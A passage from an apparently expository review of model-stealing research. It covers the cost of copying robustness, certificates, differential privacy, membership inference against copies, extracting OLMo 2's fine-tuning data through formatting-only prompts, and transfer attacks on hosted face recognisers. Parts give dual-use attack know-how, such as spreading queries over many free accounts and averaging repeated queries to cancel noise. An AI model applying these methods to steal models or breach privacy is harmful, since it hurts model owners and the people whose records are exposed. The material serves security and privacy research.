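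DFHL-RS needs even more computation. The copier alters 38.4 million images over ten steps each, whereas 200 rounds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would alter 10 million. Standard adversarial training also gives a better model. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a similar network trained this way from scratch reached 81.9% clean accuracy and 48.1% under AutoAttack, making it 8.6 points more robust than the DFHL-RS copy and 19 points more robust than the BEST copy.

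A thief can save the cost of collecting and labelling data. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images costs about $2,000 with Google and $2,400 with Amazon, and they treat the images as practically free. DFHL-RS makes 38.4 million queries, which would cost less than Amazon's labels only if each query cost less than about $0.00006. At $0.0001 each, the queries would cost $3,840.

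At the same price, BEST's 500,000 queries would cost $50, less than the $200 needed to label 5,000 images at Amazon's rate of four cents each. But a copier who planned to run adversarial training anyway could have the original model label those images once, for 50 cents. The other $49.50 spent on BEST's queries would then buy the higher clean accuracy.

Attackers may be able to avoid paying list prices. Li and colleagues suggest opening many accounts, because Amazon and Microsoft let each one analyse 5,000 images a month for free. At that rate, making 500,000 queries in a month would take 100 accounts, and running DFHL-RS in a month would take 7,680. Query volumes this large also make the owner more likely to notice the attack.

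Shafran and colleagues expect medical images to cost more to collect and label, so a model trained on them would be more attractive to copy. DFHL-RS would in principle suit this case best because the copier needs no images.

### Later attacks and larger models

Later work has extended these attacks, but not to harder problems. *DT-DFRS*, a direct successor to DFHL-RS, guides the copy with two teachers and also needs only hard labels and no real data. It improves on its baseline by 3.41% on CIFAR-10 and 3.13% on CIFAR-100. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FERD*, studied the related problem of distilling a robust model without its training data and found that robustness can differ sharply between classes even when the generated images cover every class equally. An overall figure like 39.5% could therefore hide classes with almost no robustness.

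Fewer queries would make data-free copying more practical. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing* presents a method that generates images spread evenly along the original model's decision boundaries and derives extra training examples from each answer without further queries. The paper evaluates copies by how consistently they agree with the original, so it is unclear whether the method also copies robustness.

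Experiments on deliberately copying robustness have used small images. BEST, DFHL-RS and DT-DFRS all report results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the largest original model that Yuan and colleagues attacked was a 34-layer WideResNet. Li and colleagues leave other tasks and kinds of data to future work. They also warn that training an image generator takes much more computation at ImageNet resolution, which would particularly hinder data-free attacks. None of the original models kept more than 57% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the best CIFAR-10 models now keep more than 75%.

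## What happens to robustness certificates and differential privacy

Robustness certificates and differential privacy rest on proofs, so no new attack can invalidate them, whereas a better attack could lower any measured robust accuracy. A robustness certificate proves that a classifier's answer cannot change within a stated distance of an input. It applies to one function, so a copy, which is a different function, needs its own certificate. Differential privacy applies to the procedure that trained the original, so it extends to anything later computed from the original, including a copy made without the owner's knowledge.

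### Certificates for a single network

To certify a network f at an input x with correct class y, a program called a verifier looks for the smallest lead that the correct class can have over any other class after an allowed change:

$$m(x) = \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \min_{i \ne y} \big[f(x')_y - f(x')_i\big]$$

If m(x) is positive, no allowed change to x can make the network misclassify it. Computing m(x) exactly is NP-hard, so verifiers often calculate a lower bound instead. The method that needs the least compute, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with the range of each input value and calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer.

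In the two-feature example, the original outputs sign(x₁) and the copy outputs sign(x₁ + 20·x₂). At the point (1, 0.1), a verifier could certify the original's answer against any shift smaller than 1, but it could certify the copy's answer only against shifts smaller than 1/7.

IBP can also fail to certify a robust network, because it doesn't track how the neurons' values depend on each other. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always zero, but IBP gives it a range of −2 to 2. These errors grow with each layer.

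Stolen weights compute the same function as the original, so every certificate still holds. If the weights are recovered only approximately, the certificate at x still holds if every score around x stays within e of the original's and the margin m(x) exceeds 2e. Someone who trains a copy on a finite set of the original's answers has no proof that the copy's scores stay within any such e.

### Copies with certificates of their own

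Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained certifiable copies of originals that they could not certify. The originals were seven-layer convolutional networks with adversarial training, and the copies had the same architecture. Each copy minimised

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_O(x)\,\|\,P_{\hat O}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

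P_O(x) is the set of class probabilities the original gives for an unaltered image, and P_Ô(x_adv) is the set the copy gives for the same image after an attack on the copy. The second term, L_IBP, is the copy's loss in the worst case that IBP cannot rule out. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, along with those of MTL-IBP, a similar method that uses true labels and no original model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
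|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| Copy, 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 78.8% | not reported | 64.4% |
| Original, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| Copy, 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 54.3% | not reported | 35.4% |

The "about 0%" figure comes from only ten images per original model, and the verifier could not certify any of them within 1,000 seconds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* supports the figure for CIFAR-10 with a larger sample. At a perturbation size of 2/255, it reports that 1.2% of the first 500 test images were certified for an adversarially trained original and 64.4% for the copy.

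The originals lacked these certificates, so the copies can't have inherited them. The copies' certificates come from the IBP term, which does not involve the original, and the original's answers added less than one percentage point to certified accuracy. A thief could use this method with one soft-label query per image, but would still have to run both adversarial training and IBP training.

Matching the original on clean images alone gives much weaker results. When Melis and colleagues tried this, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 72.4% to 30.7% at 2/255, and from 42.5% to 0.5% at 8/255 with a slightly different original. Certified accuracy cannot exceed these figures, because a certified image withstands every attack. Both copies had higher clean accuracy than their originals, which was also a warning sign in earlier experiments.

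The 0.5% is far below the 40.1% that Goldblum and colleagues' ResNet-18 copy kept under PGD. Both groups used the CIFAR-10 training set, so the amount of data probably does not explain the gap. Goldblum and colleagues, unlike Melis and colleagues, divided the raw scores by 30 before computing probabilities. This may have contributed to the gap, but the architectures and attacks also differed.

Shao and colleagues proved that a copy can keep the original's robust radius under ideal conditions. The copy must fit its training objective perfectly, that objective must match the original's input gradients as well as its answers, and the certified region must lie where the networks are linear. An attacker is unlikely to meet these conditions, since prediction services do not normally return gradients.

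### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates to networks that are too large for a verifier. The owner adds random noise to an image many times, runs an ordinary network f on each noisy version, and returns the class with the most votes. The resulting smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big]$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance d from x. The noise leaves the image on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for d gives

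$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that a flat boundary is the worst case, so g's answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance R of x, whatever the shape of f's boundary. With more than two classes, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, give the radius as

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

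where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes. This reduces to the two-class formula when p_B = 1 − p_A.

With σ = 0.5, an original model whose top class gets 90% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.64. If the attacker smooths the copy too, and its top class gets only 70%, the copy's radius is 0.26. If the attacker instead runs the copy once per image, there is no vote and this certificate does not apply.

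If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 image covers changes of up to about 3/255 in every value, less than half the usual 8/255. The owner estimates p from a finite number of noisy versions of the image, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99%. Certifying a copy involves running it thousands of times but requires no further queries to the original.

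The vote share is easier to copy than worst-case robustness because it is an average over random noise. If f gives its top class a share p of the votes, and the copy disagrees with f on a share q of the noisy versions of x, the copy gives that class at least p − q of the votes. With p = 90% and q = 5%, the copy's top class wins at least 85%, so its radius is at least 0.52. High fidelity therefore guarantees a certificate only if it is measured on noisy images, not just clean ones.

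### Copying a smoothed classifier

Vaishnavi and colleagues used this property to speed up the training of certifiable networks. They added fresh noise to each training image and trained the copy to match the probabilities that the original's network f gave for the noisy image. The original was a ResNet110 trained on CIFAR-10 with SmoothMix, a slower method designed for smoothed classifiers. With σ = 0.25, its average certified radius was 0.550. The table compares its copies with networks of the same architectures trained directly with SmoothMix.

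| Architecture | Average radius: copied, direct | Training hours: copied, direct |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt29 | 0.558, 0.516 | 4.8, 45.2 |
| DLA | 0.554, 0.551 | 3.5, 35.6 |
| RegNetX | 0.564, 0.538 | 3.4, 15.4 |

All three copies had a slightly larger average radius than the original and took much less time to train than the direct versions. Adding random noise takes almost no computation, unlike the ten-step alterations in BEST and DFHL-RS.

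The copy's robustness seems to have come from the original's answers and not just from the noisy images. When Vaishnavi and colleagues copied an original with an average radius of only 0.064, the copy had an average radius of 0.065. A weaker original can also limit the copy's robustness. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 copied from a smaller ResNet18 had an average radius of 0.661, while a ResNet50 trained directly had 0.799.

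A thief would face two further obstacles that Vaishnavi and colleagues avoided by reusing their own models. First, they trained each copy for 200 passes over 50,000 images with fresh noise each time, which would take a thief 10 million queries. Second, they used the probabilities from f, whereas a smoothed service may return only the winning class. The thief could add noise to images before sending them and train on the returned labels, but Vaishnavi and colleagues did not test this. A thief with labelled images could do without the original model, because Cohen and colleagues' method trains on noisy images with true labels and takes little longer than ordinary training.

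Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, attacked a smoothed service that returned only hard labels. They copied a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 with DisGUIDE, which generates its own images. As they raised σ from 0.01 to 0.10, the copy became less accurate, but so did the original. They conclude that smoothing does not prevent this kind of copying, and that any protection comes at least partly from making the original worse. They measured the copies' accuracy but not their certified radii.

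### Why differential privacy survives copying

Owners usually get differential privacy from DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, the trainer shortens any record's gradient that is longer than a limit C, sums the gradients for the batch, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC. The limit keeps any single record from moving the weights far, and the noise hides the small effect each record still has. Privacy accounting then computes an overall ε and δ from the noise level, batch size and number of steps.

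If a model was trained with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a copy made only from its answers has the same ε and δ for the original's training records. Let M(D) be the weights that private training produces from dataset D, and let r be everything else that affects the copy, such as the copier's own images and random choices, none of which depends on D. The copier chooses queries, reads the answers and trains on them, so the copy is a function h(M(D), r).

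Take any set T of possible copies, and let S_r be the set of original weights that would lead to a copy in T for a given r. For any dataset D′ that differs from D in one record,

$$\Pr[h(M(D),r) \in T] = \Pr[M(D) \in S_r] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in S_r] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[h(M(D'),r) \in T] + \delta$$

The middle inequality is the definition of differential privacy applied to the original model, and averaging over r completes the proof. This is the post-processing property, and it holds for hard labels, soft labels and even stolen weights. The privacy guarantee does not weaken as the number of queries grows, because the owner added all the noise before the first query arrived.

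In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) apply similar reasoning to originals without differential privacy. The copy learns about the private records only through the original, so an attack on the copy can't be more powerful than the best attack on the original. But if the original has no privacy guarantee, this sets no numerical limit on how much either model leaks.

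### From epsilon to an attacker's success rate

Because the copy keeps the same ε and δ, the two limits that differential privacy sets on membership inference apply to the copy as well. In terms of the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members that the attacker identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of outsiders that the attacker wrongly accuses, the first limit is

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta$$

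and the second is

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - \delta - \mathrm{FPR})$$

The table shows the highest true-positive rate that both limits allow when δ is negligible.

| ε | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 1% | FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 20.1% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 took part in a study. An attacker with a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly identifies about 99 of the other 9,900 as participants. On average, the attacker correctly identifies fewer than three participants at ε = 1 and at most about 20 at ε = 3.

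Some models trained with differential privacy have an ε so large that these limits are meaningless. Jin and colleagues trained a face classifier with DP-SGD, and the version that kept 97.3% accuracy had an ε of about 115 million.

Known attacks can still fail when ε is large. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) reports that very small amounts of training noise reduced its attack to chance, even though the provable ε was very large. A patient whose record is in a copied model may therefore be safer than the bound suggests, but without a small ε there is no guarantee against a better attack.

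### Limits of the inherited guarantee

The differential privacy guarantee covers the original's training records but not the data the copier uses for queries. If a second hospital copies the first hospital's model by sending it scans of its own patients, the copy trains directly on those scans. Jagielski and colleagues found that distillation gives little privacy to the data used to train the copy. To protect its patients, the second hospital would also need to train the copy with differential privacy.

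The proof also assumes that the copier's other data does not depend on D. If the copier has obtained part of the first hospital's private dataset, removing a patient from D could also remove that patient from the copier's data, and the proof would no longer apply. If the copier instead gets a scan of the same patient from an independent source, the first hospital's guarantee for its own record still holds, but the copy can memorise the other scan, which may reveal the same diagnosis.

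One person may also have several records in D. The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, so for a person with k records the factor e^ε applies k times. If the guarantee is ε = 1 per scan, a patient with ten scans gets only ε = 10, which is almost no protection. Similarly, if a copier combines answers from two models trained separately on the same records, the two values of ε add up.

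Someone who buys the copy cannot verify any of this by inspecting it. The buyer would need proof that the owner trained the original with differential privacy and that the copier used no other private data, and a copier who stole the model is not a reliable source for either. Membership attacks can disprove a claimed guarantee. If an attack on repeated runs of the training procedure achieved a true-positive rate of 30% at a false-positive rate of 1%, ε would have to be at least ln 30, or about 3.4, ignoring δ and sampling error. A failed attack does not confirm the guarantee, because the attack may have been weak.

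### Noise added to answers

If the owner adds noise to each answer instead of training with differential privacy, each query uses up part of a limited privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, k answers that each have a guarantee of ε have a combined guarantee of kε. If ε is 0.01 per answer, the total is 1 after 100 answers and would be 5,000 after the 500,000 queries that BEST needed for its most robust copy. More careful accounting gives lower totals, but they still grow with the number of queries.

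Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, show how an attacker can exploit a service that keeps adding the same amount of noise. The attacker sends each query many times and averages the answers, doubling the number of repeats until the average is precise enough. A hundred repeats reduce the typical error to a tenth. The attacker can then solve for the weights of a logistic regression model as if there were no noise.

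Yan and colleagues propose monitoring how much each user, or group of colluding users, has learned about the model and adding more noise as that amount grows. They designed this defence mainly to keep the model secret, but a service that uses differential privacy to protect training records also needs to track its privacy budget. Once the budget runs out, the service must stop answering queries or accept a weaker privacy guarantee.

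PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a framework from 2016, avoids this problem by answering a limited number of queries and then releasing a model trained on the answers. The owner divides the private records into separate groups and trains one teacher model on each. The teachers vote on the labels of non-private inputs, and the owner adds noise to the vote counts before choosing the winner. Because each record belongs to only one group, it can change at most one teacher's vote. If 180 of 250 teachers vote for one class and 70 for another, removing a record can change the counts to 179 and 71 at most, a difference the noise easily hides.

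The owner then trains a student model on these labels and releases only the student. The private records affect the student only through the noisy votes, so unlimited queries to the student use up no more of the privacy budget. A thief who copies the student gets a model with the same privacy guarantee. If the thief could query the teachers directly, every new answer would weaken that guarantee.

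Jin and colleagues use randomised smoothing to protect the people who send queries rather than the people in the training data. If a smoothed health service gives the same answer for every input within a certified radius of a patient's details, someone who sees the answer cannot tell which of those inputs the patient sent. Patients who use an unsmoothed copy of the service do not get this protection.

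### Private records do not make the model secret

Differential privacy for training records limits how much a model can depend on any one record. It does not stop anyone from copying the model, because a thief wants what the model has learned from thousands of records together. For example, a face recogniser that would work equally well without any one person's photograph is good for privacy, but it is just as useful to a thief.

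Experiments show no consistent effect of differentially private training on how hard a model is to copy. *ML-Doctor* (2021) tested DP-SGD against several attacks on image classifiers. DP-SGD stopped membership inference in almost all cases. Model stealing became harder on STL10 and the face dataset UTKFace, but it was no harder on Fashion-MNIST and became easier on CelebA, another face dataset.

In *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, Trieu, Javadi Jahantigh and Basilakis (2026) copied classifiers that detect a fault in a car part from sensor readings. They trained the original classifiers with different amounts of DP-SGD noise and gave the attacker hard labels for 30% of the test data and for an equal number of slightly altered readings. At a noise level of 0.1, which gives almost no formal privacy, the copy was 9.7 percentage points less accurate than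 the original. The gap shrank to 4.9 points at a noise level of 1.0, where ε is around 1, and to 2.4 points at 2.0.

In these figures, the copy gets closer to the original as noise increases, which does not support Trieu and colleagues' conclusion that more noise makes copying harder. But the narrower gap does not prove that copying became easier, because the originals were also getting worse. In a similar test with a smaller set of queries, the original's accuracy fell from about 72% to about 60% on a two-class task where guessing would get about half right. Measuring fidelity would have shown more directly how well each copy imitated its original.

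Private training may also make a stolen copy harder to identify. Szyller and Asokan (2022) found in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* that training with ε = 3 weakened the watermarks owners use to prove a model is theirs.

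## Private training data that leaks through a copy

A copy trained on a model's answers may reveal the original's private training records, even though it had no direct access to them. Several research groups have proposed distillation as a privacy defence because it removes this access, but the protection isn't guaranteed unless the owner trained the original with differential privacy. Researchers therefore have to attack copies to find out how much they reveal.

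### The likelihood-ratio attack

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski and colleagues tested copies with the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), a strong form of membership inference. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target model, and includes the record in question in the training data of half of them. Each shadow model gives the record a raw score for its correct class. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that did not. If the target gives the record a score s, the attacker computes

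$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve. Suppose shadow models that trained on a hospital scan give it an average score of 8, the others give it 5, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 7 from the target is then about 4.5 times as likely if the scan was in its training data. An attack that only checks for a low loss would mistake many easy scans for members, because every model scores them highly. LiRA avoids this by comparing each scan with itself.

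Jagielski and colleagues adapted the attack to copies in two ways. In the transfer version, the shadow models imitate only the original, and the attacker applies the resulting curves to the copy. In the end-to-end version, the attacker also makes a copy of each shadow model and fits the curves to the copies' scores. This requires knowing which inputs the copier sent to the original, and an attacker who bought the copy instead of making it may not know them.

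They ran the attacks on CIFAR-10, WikiText103 (Wikipedia articles), Purchase100 (shopping records) and Texas100 (hospital records). For CIFAR-10, they removed 5,275 near-duplicate images and trained the originals on a set of 30,000. They then trained the copies on the originals' probabilities for the other 14,725.

### Records that copying does not protect

Copying reduced leakage on average, but some records gained little protection. For 5% of records, the end-to-end attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points between the original and the copy on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on Purchase100 and less than 4 on Texas100. A small drop matters little for a record that was already hard to identify, but the records most exposed in the original also tended to be the most exposed in the copy. Unusual records are generally the easiest to identify, so a patient with a rare condition may gain the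 least protection from copying.

These figures come from more than 1,000 trained models, so they describe a record's average exposure over many repetitions, whereas a thief has only one copy. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the small set of records LiRA flags most confidently changes considerably from one run to the next, although its ranking of records remains informative. It also concluded that earlier work had overstated LiRA's effectiveness, because the attack loses much of its advantage against models that are well protected from overfitting. Copies of such models should leak less too, since a copy can't contain more about the records than the original's answers revealed.

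### How answers about other images reveal a record

To find out how the information reaches the copy, Jagielski and colleagues built an attack that uses only the original's answers to the copier's queries. For each private record and each query, the attacker fits one curve to the answers of shadow models that trained on the record and another to the answers of those that did not. The attacker then multiplies the likelihood ratios across queries.

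The attack worked no better than chance until the researchers looked at the score for the private record's class instead of the query image's class, and kept only the ten queries whose answers depended most on the record. For one private record, a photograph of a red parrot, the attack used the answers to ten other images to tell with 73% accuracy whether the photograph had been in the original model's training data. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red colours. Training on the parrot had made the original slightly more likely to label them as birds, and a copy trained on those answers learns the same tendency.

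*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) provides further evidence that the probabilities for other classes carry this information. A copy trained without any inputs of one class could still classify some held-out inputs of that class. Removing the class from the probabilities instead made test performance much worse. Setting the smallest probabilities to zero also reduced test performance, so a service that returns only its top few probabilities might leak less.

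Hard labels would probably leak less as well. Jagielski and colleagues rescaled the original's scores to make its probabilities more or less decisive. At the most decisive setting, which is close to a hard label, the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1% was about a quarter of the share at the least decisive setting. When the researchers put the near-duplicates back into CIFAR-10, private images with a near-duplicate among the queries became easier to identify. A thief who queries a medical model with scans from the same region could therefore learn more about the patients in its training data than one who uses unrelated pictures.

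### What a thief gains from the copy

A thief who suspects that a record was in the training data would probably learn more by sending it to the original model, if they still have access, than by testing the copy. But that query would count towards the owner's limits and appear in the owner's logs. The thief can examine the copy offline, as often as necessary, and see its probabilities and gradients even if the original returns only labels. The copy also remains available after the owner closes the thief's account. If a patient withdraws consent and the hospital retrains its model without their scan, copies of the old model may still contain traces of the scan.

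Training the shadow models takes the most computation. Jagielski and colleagues used 100 for most attacks, and their CIFAR-10 networks took less than 15 seconds each to train. Most thieves could not train 100 imitations of a large commercial model, though they might manage with smaller ones. The attacker also needs data similar to the private records and, for the standard attack, the record itself.

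Copying can also make the original easier to attack. In *GLiRA* (2024), an attacker who does not know the original's architecture or training data trains shadow models on the original's answers, so that they behave more like it. An owner who suspects that a model is a copy could also use the method to test whether queries in the owner's logs were part of that model's training data.

### Memorised text in language models

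A copy of a language model may end up being trained on some of the original's private data, because the original can reproduce that data in its outputs. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted OLMo 2, an open language model, with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. The model generated both a question and an answer, and many of the results were nearly identical to examples from its fine-tuning data. Comparing meaning instead of exact wording revealed at least ten times as many matches. On most benchmarks, a smaller OLMo 2 model fine-tuned on about 930,000 of these extracted examples scored close to one trained on the real data, but it was much worse at following precise instructions.

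Barbero and colleagues conclude that distillation partly trains a copy on the original model's training data. Their method needs control over the formatting, which closed services normally don't allow. The data was valuable mainly to a competitor and did not consist of private personal records.

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to model theft, in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They trained the original models on 5,500 instructions with answers, then copied them using 5,500 different ones, after checking for duplicates and similar wording. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. The best attack against the GPT-2 original had an AUC of 0.98. The same attack averaged about 0.68 against the largest GPT-2 copies, across six distillation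 methods.

These copies leaked much less than the original, but the attacks still did better than chance. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the seven attacks identified an average of 7.4% of the members of the private training data from the largest GPT-2 copies, compared with 5% for guessing. Smaller copies leaked less and were less capable. Copies trained on the original's generated text, the method most available to a thief, leaked more than copies made by most of the other methods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this text contains sentences from the private data.

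They also report that copies memorise 11.35% of the samples that the original memorises, but this claim is stronger than their measurement supports. For 11.35% of samples, the copy reproduced the same number of tokens as the original, out of a possible 32, and that number could be small.

Two other experiments gave conflicting results on whether a copy memorises more than a model of the same size trained directly on the private data. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web texts and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter copy. They counted a text as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. The original memorised 0.33% of the texts, the copy 0.07%, and a directly trained small model 0.17%.

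The copy inherited only 18 of the 1,955 texts that the original memorised and the small model did not. A second copy, trained on generated text instead of probabilities, memorised texts at the same overall rate but inherited 50. Borkar and colleagues argue that matching probabilities lets a small model remain uncertain about a difficult text, while ordinary training trains it to reproduce every word.

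Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found the reverse. Their copies, trained on the original model's translations of a large corpus, reproduced the corpus's own translations 3.4% more often than models of the same size trained directly on the corpus. Of the translations each model reproduced, the share it could complete from at most three-quarters of the source sentence was 57% higher for the copies. Yet the copies had seen only 18.4% of the corpus's translations, the ones that the original model had repeated exactly.

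The two studies used different tasks and definitions of memorisation, which may explain the disagreement. Both found that copies memorise less than their originals. But in both, the copier used the private inputs as prompts. An ordinary thief would not have those inputs, and their own prompts may bring out fewer memorised passages.

Overall attack accuracy can also hide a change in who is exposed. In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) found that attacks were similarly accurate on originals and copies, but the copies protected members less well and non-members better. For a patient whose record is in the training data, the weaker protection of members matters more.

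### Private records shown to the teacher

On-policy distillation, a newer form of distillation, puts different data at risk. The student model writes its own answers during training, and a larger teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. The teacher may also see a reference answer that the student does not. For example, a hospital could give both models a description of a case, but give only the teacher a doctor's confidential notes. The notes would then influence the student only through the teacher's probabilities.

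Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, investigated whether an outsider can tell which records the hospital used. These records belong to whoever runs the distillation and were not part of the teacher's training data, so the results apply mainly to companies distilling models with permission. A thief who distilled a model using private notes would expose those notes too, but would need the teacher's probabilities for text written by the student, which many services do not provide.

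The attacker already has a case description x and its notes, and wants to know whether the pair was in the training set. First, the attacker trains eight reference models in the same way as the student, but without that record. The attacker then gives the student both the description and the notes and has it write eight answers. For each token y_t in an answer, the attacker compares the student's probability with the highest probability from any reference model k:

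$$d_t = \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \max_k \log p_k(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A positive d_t means that the student assigns the token a higher probability than every reference model does. In one experiment, only 7% of tokens had a positive value, so the other tokens would dominate a simple average. The attack multiplies only the negative values by 0.04 before averaging.

This attack had an average AUC of 0.875 across 15 students covering mathematics, medicine and programming. The best existing attack on each student averaged 0.614. Most of the improvement came from examining newly written answers instead of the fixed reference answer, because the strongest existing attack averaged 0.826 when Lu and colleagues applied it to the same new answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their attack identified between 21% and 74% of members, depending on the student.

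The attack still worked when the attacker could see only the student's most likely next token and not the probabilities, with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85. This version needed an average of 4,000 to 8,200 queries per record, depending on the student. A strict query limit could block it on a hosted service, but not on a model the attacker has downloaded.

Lu and colleagues also tested two defences on one of the smaller students. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and DP-LoRA does the same with differential privacy at an ε of about 8. Each cell gives the attack's AUC, then the student's accuracy gain from distillation in percentage points.

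| Training method | Mathematics | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.92, +5.0 | 0.97, +4.0 | 0.85, +0.6 |
| LoRA | 0.65, +2.5 | 0.79, +2.5 | 0.66, +0.1 |
| DP-LoRA | 0.49, +1.7 | 0.50, +0.0 | 0.51, +0.1 |

DP-LoRA reduced the attack's success to chance level, but it also removed most or all of the benefit of distillation. Since an ε of 8 guarantees very little privacy, a stronger attack might still succeed.

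The experiments favored the attacker, who knew the teacher, the starting model and the training settings, and had other data from the same source. When the reference models for the mathematics students trained on a different collection of problems, the AUC fell from 0.83–0.93 to 0.72–0.88. The mathematics students also trained on only 512 problems, about eight times each, and in a separate run the leakage grew as training went on.

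Half of the records in each test were members, which is rarely true in practice. In the previous section's example of a hospital with 100 study participants among 10,000 patients, even the 74% rate would mean correctly identifying 74 participants and wrongly identifying 99 other patients as participants.

### Robust models can reveal more about their training data

Protecting a model against manipulated inputs can make its training records easier to identify. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) compared ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained ones in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. One of their attacks guesses that an image was in the training set if the model is confident about the image's correct class. Another does the same after altering the image adversarially. The table shows the share of correct guesses when half the images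 come from the training set, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, unaltered image | Robust model, unaltered image | Robust model, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.1% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 74.9% | 75.7% |

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer when a training image is slightly altered, but this robustness only partly extends to new images. The robust CIFAR-10 model classified 96.1% of altered training images correctly, but only 46.6% of altered test images. An attacker could therefore guess that an image was in the training set whenever the model classifies its altered version correctly, and be right about 75% of the time. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) describes the same mechanism, in which a robust model is less sensitive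 to small changes in its training images but more sensitive to which images it trained on. In Song and colleagues' experiments, methods that give provable robustness also increased leakage.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of privacy, however. An attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on everyone else is right only 50.05% of the time, yet it fully exposes the membership of those few people. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* that many older attacks have particular trouble identifying the records a model has memorised most. They repeated the comparison with LiRA and confirmed that adversarial training can increase leakage. Among adversarially trained models, though, the more robust ones did not necessarily leak more. An owner who already uses adversarial training may therefore be able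 to make the model more robust without increasing leakage further.

Both groups attacked the robust models directly, so their results don't show how much of the extra leakage would reach a copy. The table suggests that the amount would differ between datasets. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the extra leakage was visible in the model's confidence on unaltered photographs, which a copy could pick up without becoming robust. On Yale Face and Fashion-MNIST, more than half of the extra leakage appeared only when the attacker altered the images. A copy made with ordinary queries would probably lose much of that leakage along with the robustness, while attacks designed to copy robustness, such as BEST, might preserve more of both.

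## Using a copy to attack the original

A copy can also help an attacker get past a protection that the original still has. A company can keep a face recogniser's gradients secret by hosting it on its own servers, but a customer can copy the recogniser, alter photographs until the copy misclassifies them, and send those photographs to the original.

### How the attack works

The attacker runs PGD or another gradient-based attack on the copy offline. The attacker then sends only the finished images to the original, so each attempt takes one query. This helps when failures are easily noticed, as in face-scan payment, where a few rejected scans might lock the account.

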